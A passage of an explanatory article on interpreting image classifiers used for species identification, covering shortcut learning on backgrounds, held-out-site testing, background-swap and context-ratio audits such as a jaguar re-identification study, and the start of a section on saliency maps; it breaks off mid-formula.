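# Interpretability of Image Classifiers Used for Identification in the Field

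## How an image classifier identifies species and why its accuracy does not show what it relies on

Field identification means naming a species, an individual animal, a material or a disease from a photograph taken where it was found. People have long identified things in the field with guides and field marks, the visible traits, such as a wing bar or a leaf margin, that experts use to tell one kind from another. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a list of names with a score for each. The names are often right, but neither the user nor the developer can tell from them which part of the picture mattered. Interpretability research tries to find that out. *Explainable AI for Biodiversity Monitoring and Ecological Image Analysis* (Bent, Houliston and colleagues, 2026) uses "interpretability" only for models designed so that people can understand their structure, and "explainability"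 for methods that characterise why a trained model gave a certain output. In common usage "interpretability" covers both.

Many species identifications now start with an image classifier. iNaturalist is a nonprofit whose free app suggests names for photographs of wild organisms. Its executive director, Scott Loarie, said in CBS News' *How iNaturalist app users have fun while aiding science* that about six million people use it each month. Its users have contributed some 300 million sightings. Wildlife Insights, a platform for photographs from camera traps (unattended cameras that fire when an animal passes), offers to label thousands of images within minutes. Land managers act on such results. In Montana Public Radio's *How phone-toting citizen-scientists help stop the spread of invasive species* (2026), Bryce Maxell of the Montana Natural Heritage Program credits iNaturalist with helping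 to eliminate more than a dozen populations of invasive species before they spread out of control. In Montana, a team of experts checks the identifications before alerts go out.

### From pixels to a name

A photograph of a small brown bird at the edge of a reedbed might be scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the classifier receives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. These numbers are its only input, so it is not given the bird's outline or told that the bird is the subject.

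The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, its activations, from the previous list. In a convolutional network, a layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. At every position it multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and adds up the products. A 3 by 3 filter with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right gives 0 on an even patch of sky, and 3 where the brightness rises from 0 on the left to 1 on the right. It therefore responds to vertical edges. Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones, so their activations depend on larger areas and more complicated patterns.

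A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches. *BioCLIP* (Stevens, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trained a standard one, ViT-B/16, on more than 450,000 taxonomic labels. The 16 is the width of a patch in pixels, so a 224 × 224-pixel image yields 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others. So even in the first layer, the list for a patch of wing can include information from a patch of reeds on the far side of the picture.

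Both designs end in a representation, the list of numbers that a layer computes for an image. Call the last one h. In an ordinary classifier, every species k has its own list of weights w_k and a constant b_k, and its class score is

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add". (BioCLIP instead compares the image's representation with one computed from the text of the name.) A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

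p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Real representations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let h = (2, 1), and let the classifier cover three species with weights (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 0) for C, with all constants zero. The scores are 3, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 28.5, so the probabilities are roughly 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The first entry of h adds 2 to the scores of both A and B, so A's lead over B comes entirely from the second entry. That entry might be large when the bird has a pale wing bar or when reeds fill the background, and neither the weights nor the activations are labelled to show which.

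Softmax makes the probabilities for the listed species add up to one, however poor the best match, so a photograph of a species that is not on the list still produces names. In *Image recognition in iRecord*, Skinner and Hutchinson describe the classifiers in the UK Biological Records Centre's recording scheme and warn that it is risky to read such a probability as the chance that an identification is right. It depends heavily on the model and on its training images, which are very numerous for some species and very few for others. The iRecord app therefore converts the probabilities into coloured bands, with red up to 39%, amber from 40% to 69%, and green from 70%, which Species A would narrowly reach at 0.71.

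Deployed systems often add further stages to this basic classifier. In iRecord, a model from the Dutch natural history institute Naturalis first identifies the taxonomic group of the photograph's main subject, then passes the photograph to a classifier for that group. iNaturalist pairs its image model with a "Geomodel", which takes a location and returns the species most likely to occur there. An auditor has to know which stages were running, because a correct suggestion may depend largely on the location and only a little on the photograph.

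### What training strengthens

The weights come from training. For each photograph with a known label y, the training program computes a loss, L = −log p_y, which is small when the right species has a high probability. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. For the final layer the shift has a simple form:

change in w_k = η (t_k − p_k) h

Here t_k is 1 for the correct species and 0 for the rest, and η is a small step size. If the bird in the example is species A, then A's weights move by η × 0.29 × (2, 1), and B's move in the opposite direction by η × 0.26 × (2, 1). Each active entry gains weight for A in proportion to its size. The formula is the same whether the entry responded to the bird or to the reeds. Over many photographs, weight for A builds up on entries that tend to be active when the label is A and inactive otherwise. Training also adjusts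 the earlier layers to lower the loss, so they develop activations that help to separate the labels, but nobody names these activations.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the thing being identified, such as its usual background. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts by their performance, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. They suspect that the problem is common to all learning systems, including biological ones.

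Classifiers trained on field photographs have many opportunities to rely on something other than the organism. Bent and colleagues point out that ecological training sets are often unbalanced, gathered opportunistically, or limited to a few sites. They cite a classifier that told groups of birds apart by background habitat, and they warn that a detector may mistake ice patches, shadows or boat wakes for animals. iNaturalist's help page *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly* gives a similar warning that training teaches the model to recognise typical iNaturalist photos of a species rather than the species itself. The model will probably fail to identify pinned insects, for instance, because most of its training photographs show insects in the wild.

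Habitat is good evidence for identifying a species, and naturalists routinely use it. They know when they are using it, so they can set it aside for a bird blown off course. Skinner and Hutchinson want to bring ecological information into iRecord's suggestions, either as an extra input to the model or as a check on its output, and the people who verify records could know that either was being used. But verifiers are not told when a model relies on habitat cues it learned from the backgrounds of photographs. If they accept the model's identification partly because the habitat fits, they may be counting the same evidence twice.

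### How a dichotomous key differs

A person who identifies a species with a dichotomous key can retrace the steps that led to its name. The key consists of paired descriptions of visible traits, and each choice between two descriptions leads either to another pair or to a species. The University of Michigan's Michigan Flora app is a current example. In CBS News' *University of Michigan app helps users identify plants without relying on internet*, Brad Ruhfel, who manages the research collection at the university's herbarium, explained that the user compares both descriptions with the plant, picks the better fit, and continues until there are no more pairs. Pressing an underlined technical term brings up its definition.

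An identification key to eight species needs seven pairs of contrasting descriptions, because each choice splits one group into two. If the splits are even, identifying a plant takes only three choices. Someone who reaches the wrong species can recheck those three choices and find, for example, that the leaf margin was finely toothed, not smooth. The classifier gets from pixels to a name through a very large number of multiplications, with no intermediate choices that a person could recheck in this way.

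Keys also have drawbacks. The result depends on how well the user judges the plant's traits, and the user gets stuck when the deciding trait is absent, as when a choice depends on the fruit and the plant is still in flower. A classifier still returns a name, using whatever cues remain. People like that, but it also makes a correct name weak evidence that the classifier used the right trait.

### Two rules with the same score

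Suppose two similar warbler species live in different habitats, one mainly in reeds and the other mainly in scrub. Each appears in its usual habitat in 90% of its photographs. Only one species has a pale wing bar, and the relevant part of the wing is visible in 80% of photographs. The test set contains equal numbers of photographs of each species.

A rule that uses only the habitat is right 90% of the time. A rule that uses the wing bar when the wing is visible, and guesses when it is hidden, is also right 90% of the time (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9). At a site where both warblers live in reeds, again in equal numbers, the habitat rule gives every bird the same name, so its accuracy falls to 50%. The wing-bar rule stays at 90% as long as the wings are visible as often as before.

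Training can produce a classifier that combines the two rules, because the combination is more accurate than either rule alone. If the classifier uses the wing when it is visible and the habitat otherwise, its accuracy at the original sites is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98, assuming that the wing's visibility is unrelated to the habitat.

| Rule | Original sites | Site where both species share one habitat |
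|---|---|---|
| Habitat only | 90% | 50% |
| Wing bar; guess if hidden | 90% | 90% |
| Wing bar; habitat if hidden | 98% | 90% |

The combined rule is probably the most realistic of the three, and it makes the auditor's job harder because a model that uses the background may also use the bird. The auditor has to measure how much the model's performance depends on each cue, and in which photographs.

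Photographs in the original test set are enough to tell the two 90% rules apart, even though the rules' overall scores are the same. Under the same assumption, the rules disagree on 18% of the photographs (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). In the 10% of photographs that show a bird in the other species' habitat, the habitat rule is always wrong, while the wing-bar rule is still right 90% of the time. This comparison requires a record of the habitat in each photograph.

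### What published accuracy figures measure

iNaturalist updates its image model every month or two. The version announced on 7 January 2026 by loarie, in *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa* (2026), covers 112,613 taxa, mostly species but with some genera and families among them. The figure was 55,000 in 2022. In May iNaturalist (2026) announced a further update with over 1,300 new taxa. In July iNaturalist (2026) released yet another model and moved its phone app from version 2.20 to a slightly simplified form of version 2.30, so the phone and the website do not run quite the same classifier. An audit that does not record the version it examined will soon be hard to interpret.

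Even this list leaves out most species. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions*, a species needs at least 100 photos from at least 60 observations to enter the model. If no species in a genus or family qualifies, iNaturalist may train on the genus or family as a whole. Users have documented more than 550,000 species, according to iNaturalist's *A Community for Naturalists*, so the January model could name at most about a fifth of them.

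According to loarie, iNaturalist estimates accuracy on 1,000 random "Research Grade" observations from each group, all excluded from training. Research Grade generally means that the user community has agreed on the species. iNaturalist's *New Computer Vision Model (v2.16) with over 1,000 new species!* reported an average accuracy of 90.7% for an earlier model, released in October 2024 with 94,758 taxa, and charted the image model's results with and without location separately.

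Such a figure measures how often the model agrees with the community on the kind of photographs that users submit. The community's names are presumably usually right, but they are not fully independent of the model, because the app suggests a name before other people confirm or refine it. A more important limit here is that a random sample of new observations comes from much the same places, seasons and photographers as the training set. It therefore tests the model on new photographs but not on held-out sites, meaning places from which no photograph went into training. In the warbler example, the habitat rule would still score 90% on a new random sample from the original sites, and a larger sample would only make that estimate more precise.

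In a much larger evaluation, Skinner and Hutchinson ran the Naturalis classifier on more than 6.2 million images from accepted records, covering almost 18,000 species in 75 taxonomic groups. The classifier ranked the correct species first for 83% of the images and in the top three for 89%. Its accuracy varied by group, from 92% for moths and 87% for butterflies down to 14% for mosses and 10% for liverworts. In a case study of mayflies, caddisflies and stoneflies, its first suggestion was right for 80% of adults and 40% of juveniles.

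The evaluation also separates two kinds of average accuracy. Image accuracy gives every photograph equal weight and comes close to what a typical user will experience. Species accuracy gives every species equal weight, however rare it is. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 855 of 900 photographs of a common moth and 40 of 100 photographs of a scarce one. Image accuracy is 895/1000, or 89.5%. Species accuracy is the mean of 95% and 40%, or 67.5%. For moths in the real evaluation, the two figures were 92% and 80%.

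The Biological Records Centre sends Naturalis verified images every year for training, and Skinner and Hutchinson do not report removing those images from the test. Some of the 83% may therefore reflect photographs the classifier was trained on, and the same reservation applies to the other results.

These breakdowns help anyone deciding whether to trust a suggestion for a moss, but they do not show which cues the model uses, because they do not sort photographs by background or by which field marks are visible. Even a low score does not reveal those cues. Mosses may do badly because an ordinary photograph does not show what distinguishes them, or because the classifier had few training examples, and Skinner and Hutchinson think both causes operate across the groups. Image accuracy for terrestrial mammals rose by 31.7 percentage points between the 2022 and 2026 evaluations, but Skinner and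 Hutchinson say they cannot determine why from their data. Better models, more training images, changes in the quality of submitted photographs and, in principle, more efficient use of backgrounds could all have contributed.

This could cause problems for invasive-species work in Montana, where users have reported more than 30 species for the first time in the state, most of them invasive. A newly arrived plant grows among plants that may be rare in the training photographs of its species, and Bent and colleagues note that camera-trap classifiers have lost substantial accuracy in new regions. Expert checking guards well against false alarms, but an invasive plant that the app labels as a common native one is probably easier to miss.

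### Where, what and whether

Researchers need other methods to find out what a classifier relies on. A feature attribution gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. In the three-species example, if the parts are the entries of h, the second entry contributes 1 to A's lead over B and the first contributes 0. If the parts are pixels or regions of the photograph, the scores can be laid over the image as a heatmap, called a saliency map. A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the representation h to test whether some property, such as the presence of reeds, can be read from h.

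Explanations of this sort can look right but be wrong. Bent and colleagues call an explanation plausible if it looks reasonable to a person, whether or not it is accurate, and faithful if it reflects what the model used to reach its output. A heatmap that follows the outline of a whale is plausible because biologists expect outlines to matter, but it may still misrepresent the model. A heatmap concentrated on water texture, a shadow or the border of the image looks like a mistake, but it may be faithful, in which case the fault is in the model. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases by looking at the heatmap, and one who hopes to see the wing bar highlighted will be tempted to stop at the first map that highlights part of the wing.

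There are three separate questions about how a classifier identifies a species: where in the image the evidence lies, what property the model uses there, and whether the output depends on that property. People often treat a method that answers one of these questions as if it answered all three.

Suppose a saliency map for the warbler gives its highest scores to the wing. If the map is faithful, the classifier's evidence lies in that region, but the map does not show which property of the region the classifier uses. The same pixels show the pale bar, the ground colour, the feather edges and the length of the wing. Even the sharpness of the patch could be a cue, since photographers focus on the bird.

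An auditor can test for dependence with a perturbation, a deliberate change to the image made to see how the output changes. In this case, the auditor paints out the bar, leaves the rest of the image alone and runs the classifier again. If the probability of species A drops from 0.71 to 0.30, the output depended on something the edit removed, probably the bar. If it drops only to 0.70, the bar made little difference in this photograph, perhaps because the reeds were enough for the classifier to identify species A without it.

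A probe can also mislead by detecting information, such as habitat, that the classifier represents but does not use to choose a name. For example, the three-species classifier could have a third entry in h that is 5 when reeds are present and 0 when they are not, with a weight of 0 for all three species. A probe trained on h would detect reeds perfectly, but the class scores would remain 3, 2 and 0 with or without them.

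## Testing whether the model recognises the organism or its surroundings

An auditor can learn a good deal about a classifier by choosing or altering photographs and comparing the scores, without looking inside the model. Photographs from held-out sites are the easiest place to start.

### Holding out sites and dates

A camera trap photographs the same log, path or rock face for months. If one camera sees mostly raccoons, a classifier can learn to identify raccoons by the log. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) measures this effect using 57,868 images from 20 camera locations in the American Southwest. The images cover 15 classes of animal, some of them single species, such as coyote, and others groups, such as birds. Because all the cameras were in one region, the fauna and flora stayed much the same from site to site while the backgrounds changed.

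"Recognition in Terra Incognita" set aside nine camera-trap locations for testing and one for tuning. At the other ten, it trained a network on images from even-numbered days and tested it on images from odd-numbered days. This tested the same network on new days at known locations and on images from new locations. On whole images, the network's error rate was 19.06% at known locations and 41.04% at new ones.

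They alternated days between training and testing to keep the effect of season separate from the effect of place. If they had trained on everything before a certain date and tested on everything after it, the known-site test would also have contained new vegetation and a different mix of animals.

When images are split by date alone, test accuracy does not measure how well the model would do at a new camera. In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2024) split images from 176 cameras in Kenya and 148 in Nepal by time, so that the training and test sets both covered the whole survey area. This suited their purpose, which was to see how classification errors affect ecological estimates for an area that already has cameras.

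A random split by image is worse still. A single animal's visit triggers a burst of near-identical frames, and some will land in the training set and others in the test set. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes a way to prevent this, developed for a model of UK wildlife. It links two images if their filenames point to the same capture event or if software measures them as nearly identical. Images connected by a chain of links form a group, and the whole group goes into the training, validation or test set. Even so, 16–18% of the validation and test images shared a camera's view with a training image, with different content. To prevent the sets from sharing backgrounds, the auditor has to group images by site.

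Test images from another source also need checking for duplicates. Fergus evaluated the model on photographs from MammalWeb, a separate citizen-science archive, and found that 1,039 of the 21,640 images (4.8%) were exact copies of images in the model's own archive. Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy.

### Comparing whole images with crops

Cropping an image to a rectangle around the animal removes most of the scene. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on such crops instead of whole images, the error rate fell to 8.14% at known sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap between the two error rates shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, but the ratio of new-site to known-site error rose slightly, from 2.2 to 2.4.

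Part of the improvement from cropping arises because the classifier receives far more detail and no longer has to locate the animal. The network took inputs of 299 by 299 pixels. When a photograph 2,048 pixels wide is shrunk to fit, an animal 300 pixels wide shrinks to about 44 pixels, whereas in a crop it can fill most of the input. An auditor therefore cannot use the difference between whole-image and crop accuracy as a measure of reliance on the background.

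The gap remains because a crop still contains a lot of the site. Fergus's procedure, for example, pads the box around the animal on every side by 20% of its longer side and then expands it to a square. A box of 100 by 60 pixels becomes a crop of 140 by 140, 69% of which lies outside the original box. The site also affects the animal's own pixels. Some cameras in the 2018 study used infrared light and others a white flash, and a camera's height and angle determine which parts of an animal it usually records.

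Beery and colleagues found a similar overall mix of classes at the new sites, so a difference in animals does not seem to explain the gap in accuracy. Training on more photographs from the original training sites did not close the gap. With a quarter, half and all of the training images, accuracy on crops from new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%.

Cropped images also did better in later work. Fergus cites a large comparison in which cropping improved macro-F1 by around 25%. F1 balances missed animals against false identifications, and macro-F1 averages it over species with equal weight. According to *GreenCrossingAI* (2025), Vyskočil and colleagues halved the error at new locations by removing background information, though whole images keep context that might sometimes help.

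### Newer models at new sites and in later months

The gap between known and new sites is smaller with newer models. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, trained several on crops from the same 20-camera dataset. The best of them, WildCLIP, misidentified 8.3% of images at known sites and 15.5% at new ones. Error at new sites is about four points lower than in 2018, while error at known sites has hardly changed, though the comparison is rough because they filtered the images differently.

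In the same paper, one model's accuracy fell from 84.77% on African images to 16.17% on American ones. This result is much more dramatic but less useful to an auditor, because the list of species changed along with the continent. It is therefore impossible to tell how much of the fall came from unfamiliar backgrounds.

In *SatoyamaCT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) used cropped images from three regions of Japan, most of them taken at night in infrared. They trained models on two regions and tested them on the third, in each combination. A simple classifier using BioCLIP's representations correctly classified 83.9% of the cropped images in Mie, 81.6% in Shizuoka and 59.3% in Wakayama. Four models all did worst in Wakayama, by 16 to 27 percentage points.

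The model may do worse on images from Wakayama because the animals in them are harder to identify, rather than because of the backgrounds. Raccoon dogs dominate the images from Mie, while deer and boar dominate those from Wakayama. Some of the Wakayama images are also difficult for people. When two experts independently labelled a sample of the video crops, they agreed least on those from a field in Wakayama.

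Fergus's UK model had a macro-F1 of 0.991 on its own test crops and about 0.85 on the MammalWeb images, when either squirrel species counted as correct for a squirrel. The second figure includes the mistakes of the detector that finds the animals, and it covers 14 species instead of 28 classes, so the change of site may not explain the whole drop. Fergus also scored the images from 26 MammalWeb contributors whose photographs did not overlap with the training archive. Accuracy there was 90.5%, compared with 88.8% on the full set, so there is no sign that shared sites had inflated the result.

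Surroundings also change at sites already included in a model's training images. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) divided the images from 546 fixed cameras into periods of about 30 days. Without further training, BioCLIP 2, a successor to BioCLIP, was more than 90% accurate at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% accurate at 162 others. For 20 of the cameras, they then retrained the model after each period on all the labelled images so far and tested it on the next period. Average accuracy was 53.2%, compared with 75.8% without retraining. Retraining that changed fewer weights and corrected for the imbalance between common and rare species raised average accuracy to 82.2%.

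Changing vegetation, light and species mix all contributed, but so did the shortage of images of rare species. Even when Jeon and colleagues used images from every period at a site, ordinary retraining made the model worse at 214 of the 546 cameras. An auditor with enough data should hold out sites and months separately, so that a fall in accuracy at a new site is not partly due to a change of season.

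*Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) describes poor transfer to new settings as a persistent concern and repeats the usual explanation, that models overfit to irrelevant features such as backgrounds. This is probably right in many cases, but to establish it for a particular model, the auditor has to change the background and keep the animal the same.

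### Removing the background and removing the organism

This test needs three versions of each photograph: the original, one without the background, and one without the organism. *ICONIC-444* (2026) applied it to images of almonds, which make a useful control although they are not field photographs. Accuracy stayed about as high when plain blue replaced the background, but dropped to around 14% when blue covered the almonds instead, as one would expect if the background held no useful information.

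Dividing one altered score by the other gives the context ratio:

context ratio = score with the organism removed / score with the background removed

The earlier example of two warblers, with the usual habitat in 90% of photographs and the wing visible in 80%, shows how to read it. The example assumes that each rule guesses when its cue is missing. The last column shows what happens when an auditor swaps the reed and scrub backgrounds.

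| Rule | Original | Background removed | Bird removed | Context ratio | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat only | 90% | 50% | 90% | 1.80 | 10% |
| Wing bar; guess if hidden | 90% | 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 90% |
| Wing bar; habitat if hidden | 98% | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 82% |

The combined rule uses the habitat in only a fifth of the photographs, but its ratio is 1 because the ratio measures how well a model can do from the background alone. Swapping the backgrounds tests how much they matter while the bird is still in the picture, and it lowers the combined rule's accuracy by 16 percentage points. The ratio also counts correct guesses, so with two species even a rule that ignores the habitat has a ratio of 0.56, because a guess is right half the time.

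Swapping also keeps the edited image looking like a photograph, whereas blacking out or blurring the background would produce a kind of image that was not in the classifier's training data. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) uses swapping on Waterbirds, a dataset of cut-out birds pasted onto land or water scenes. It replaces each land background with a water background, and vice versa, without changing the bird's pixels.

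A detector can miss an animal against a new background for reasons other than reliance on habitat. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) placed 44 seals into 15 new environments each and ran a seal detector on the results. The detector missed the seal in 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%). Most of the misses were on beaches, rocks and snow, which sometimes obscured the animal's features. It almost never missed the seal in offices and city streets, where a detector that depended on a seal's usual surroundings should have failed most often.

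### Jaguars without backgrounds and backgrounds without jaguars

The most thorough use of the context ratio so far is in re-identification, which means recognising an individual animal, rather than its species, across photographs. Every jaguar has its own pattern of rosettes. In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) used citizen scientists' photographs of 31 jaguars in the Brazilian Pantanal to test whether models use that pattern.

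Each of 371 test photographs served in turn as a query, and the model ranked the other 370 by their similarity to it. The score for a query is its average precision, which is calculated by taking the share of correct images up to each position where the query's jaguar appears and averaging these shares. If three photographs show the query's jaguar and the model ranks them first, second and sixth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/6) / 3 = 0.83. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues averaged these scores for each jaguar and then across jaguars, so that the most photographed animals did not dominate the final figure, the mean average precision (mAP).

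To separate jaguar from background, they used SAM 3, a model that marks the pixels belonging to whatever a text prompt names. The resulting masks gave them cutouts of the jaguars alone. For the opposite version they removed the jaguar and used an image generator, FLUX.1-Fill, to paint vegetation into the gap, a technique called inpainting. Their context ratio is

context ratio = mAP(inpainted background) / mAP(jaguar cutout)

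The test covered 16 models, none of which had been trained further on these jaguars. MiewID-MSv2, which its developers had trained on wildlife, had the lowest ratio, at 0.151 / 0.292 = 0.52. I-JEPA, a general-purpose image model, had the highest, at 0.278 / 0.238 = 1.17, meaning that it matched photographs of the same jaguar better from the backgrounds than from the jaguars. Two other models also exceeded 1, meFeM-B at 1.12 and EfficientNetV2-M at 1.03, and ConvNeXtV2-Base was just below 1 at 0.997.

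The wildlife model, MiewID-MSv2, scored higher than the general-purpose EfficientNetV2-M on the cutouts (0.292 against 0.199) and lower on the backgrounds (0.151 against 0.206). The two models share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from training.

By a rough calculation, ranking the photographs at random would give an mAP of about 0.04, so the backgrounds clearly help to identify jaguars. One likely reason is that several photographs come from the same encounter. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues removed near-duplicates but compared only the cutouts, so two pictures of one jaguar on the same riverbank, in different poses, could both have stayed in.

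### How a blacked-out animal gives itself away

Painting the jaguar black would be simpler than inpainting the gap, but it would leave the animal's outline visible. The outline shows the jaguar's pose, size and position in the frame, and photographs from one encounter may well share all of these. A model can match the outlines, and the auditor will mistake this for use of the background.

Blacking out the jaguars raised MiewID-MSv2's ratio from 0.52 to 0.85 and the number of models with ratios above 1 from three to 12, out of 16. To avoid retracing the outline, Rueda-Toicen and colleagues inpainted the convex hull of each mask (the smallest shape without dents that encloses the mask).

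The order of the models hardly changed. Across a larger set of 102 models, including many versions trained further on the jaguars, the rank correlation between the two ratios was 0.96. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures give the same order, and a value near 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) Black shapes may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but they are not reliable enough to judge whether a particular model depends too much on the animal's surroundings.

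### The mirror-image test

A model can have a low context ratio and still use the wrong features of the animal, such as its build. Jaguars allow a further check because their left and right flanks have different patterns, so a mirrored photograph of the left flank shows a coat that no real jaguar has.

The mirror test compares the model's representation of a cutout, a, with its representation of the mirrored cutout, b, using cosine similarity:

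cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity between (2, 1) and (1, 2) is 4 / (√5 × √5) = 0.8. A value of 1 means the two lists are proportional, so the model cannot distinguish the coat from its reverse.

The two MiewID models had average mirror similarities of about 0.75. All but one of the others were above 0.95, and EVA-02, another general-purpose model, reached 0.997. Across the 15 neural networks in the comparison, the rank correlation between mirror similarity and context ratio was 0.307, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.36 to 0.77, which is too wide to show whether the two are related. EVA-02's context ratio was a fairly low 0.66 despite its high mirror similarity, so a good result on one test does not guarantee a good result on the other.

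High mirror similarity is more a warning sign than an error, since the model's practical task is to match photographs of the same jaguar. Developers often add mirrored copies to a training set for variety, as Fergus and Beery and colleagues did when training models to identify species. When Rueda-Toicen and colleagues tried this with jaguars, the score for matching photographs of the same flank fell from 0.716 to 0.632, while the score for matching opposite flanks barely changed, from 0.477 to 0.490.

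### What can distort the results

A cutout on a blank background may lower a model's score just because the format is unfamiliar. That would raise the context ratio and make the model appear more dependent on the background than it is. The jaguar study shows little sign of this. MiewID-MSv2 scored 0.297 on full photographs and 0.292 on cutouts, and I-JEPA scored 0.238 on both. Still, the loss from the unfamiliar format and the gain from removing distractions could have cancelled each other out.

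Inpainting can add misleading cues to an image or leave traces of the animal. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues gave the generator the same prompt for lush jungle vegetation every time, which may have left conspicuous patches on open riverbanks. They repeated the process with three random seeds, but this does not show whether a different prompt would have changed the results. Their masks sometimes missed parts of a jaguar behind leaves, and an animal's shadow or reflection can also remain after the animal is removed. A sensible control is to keep the animal, inpaint a background patch of the same size, and measure how much the score changes.

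Ratios of low scores are also unstable. If each of I-JEPA's two scores could be off by 0.02 in either direction, its ratio could be anywhere from 0.258 / 0.258 = 1.00 to 0.298 / 0.218 = 1.37. One of the models that Rueda-Toicen and colleagues trained further scored 0.129 on backgrounds and 0.669 on cutouts, and with the same errors its ratio would stay between 0.16 and 0.23. At the extreme, a model that recognises nothing and ranks at random on both versions has a ratio of about 1.

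A fall in the ratio of the background score to the cutout score does not always mean that a model uses the background less. After one kind of further training on cutouts, MiewID-MSv2's ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.31. Its cutout score rose from 0.292 to 0.472, but its background score barely changed, from 0.151 to 0.148. The model had become better at recognising the jaguars themselves, but it could still identify them from the background about as well as before. Auditors should report both scores along with the ratio.

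### Should a model be allowed to use habitat?

Suppose the tests show that a classifier does use the background. Whether that is a fault depends on the job.

The argument for letting a model use habitat is that it helps when the decisive field mark is out of sight, as it did in the combined warbler rule. Many systems already openly take into account which species are likely in a place. SpeciesNet, a global camera-trap classifier, can filter its answers by country, and Jeon and colleagues gave BioCLIP 2 a list of the species expected at each camera. In Fergus's comparison, a European model labelled two images from Britain as a raccoon and a chamois. Neither occurs there, so a list of British species would have ruled out both.

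The argument against using habitat is that it misleads most when an organism is outside its usual habitat, and those may be the records people care about most. The combined warbler rule is right about every bird in its usual habitat but only 80% of birds outside it. An ecologist who used it to find out whether the reed species was spreading into scrub would miss a fifth of the reed birds there, which would bias the survey towards the assumption it was meant to test, that the species stays in reeds.

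Classifiers can make such mistakes with high confidence. In Wakayama, the classifier that Inoshita and colleagues tested labelled some hares, boar and raccoon dogs as deer, with probabilities of about 0.97 to 0.99. Because the images were cropped, the cause may have been the prevalence of deer in the data more than the scenery. In either case, the classifier may have given more weight to which species was likely to be present than to the animal's appearance.

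The case against relying on the background is much stronger for re-identification, which researchers use to estimate how many animals there are and how far they move. A model that relies on the background may fail to recognise a known jaguar at a new site and count it as a new individual, which makes the population look larger and its members less mobile.

A developer can also keep evidence from the organism separate from evidence from its surroundings. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a way to train a classifier to ignore the background by cutting out the subject of each training image, filling the holes, and pasting the subjects onto randomly chosen backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicts the label. The developer can then add habitat information in a separate step that users can see and switch off.

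Separating the evidence of the organism from that of its surroundings also prevents the surroundings from being counted twice. Suppose a bird of the scrub species has strayed into reeds, and its wing favours the correct species by 4 to 1 while the reeds favour the other by 9 to 1. Together they give odds of 9 to 4 for the wrong species, a probability of 69%. If the image model already uses the reeds and a habitat filter counts them again, the odds become 81 to 4, or 95%. Both identifications are wrong, but iRecord's colour bands would show the first as amber and the second as green.

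A separate step may, however, lose some of the information in the photograph. A filter by country or grid square cannot distinguish a bird in the reeds from one in the scrub beside them, so a developer who wants to keep that information has to record the habitat as well as the location.

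## Computing a saliency map

A saliency map shows how much each part of a single photograph contributed to the classifier's output, whereas swapping backgrounds shows how much the classifier depends on the scene across a set of photographs. The main families of saliency methods define "contribution" differently, so they can produce different maps of the same photograph.

The auditor first has to choose which output to explain, usually the class score z_k of one species, before softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred these scores because a species' probability can also rise when the scores of other species fall. In the earlier three-species example, the scores were 3, 2 and 0, and A's probability was 0.71. If a change to the photograph lowered only B's score, from 2 to 0, A's probability would rise to 0.91, although the photograph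 would contain no stronger evidence for A.

The choice of method also depends on access to the network. Some methods need the network's weights to compute gradients, while others need only a way to submit altered photographs and read the scores.

### Input gradients

The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's value changes. Simonyan and colleagues calculated it for all three colour channels of every pixel and kept the largest magnitude:

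M_ij = max over c of |∂z_k / ∂x_ijc|

Here x_ijc is the value of colour channel c at row i and column j. If the gradients for a pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, the map shows 0.5. The minus sign disappears, so the map does not show whether more green would raise or lower the score.

Computing the map takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The backward pass is the same procedure that training uses to adjust the weights, but it continues back to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues wanted to outline whole objects, and they warned that such a map might cover only an object's most distinctive part. That would help an auditor looking for field marks. The maps are often noisy, and Bent and colleagues suggest them for quick inspection.

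A gradient describes only the effect of a small change, which can be misleading when a feature is already strong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

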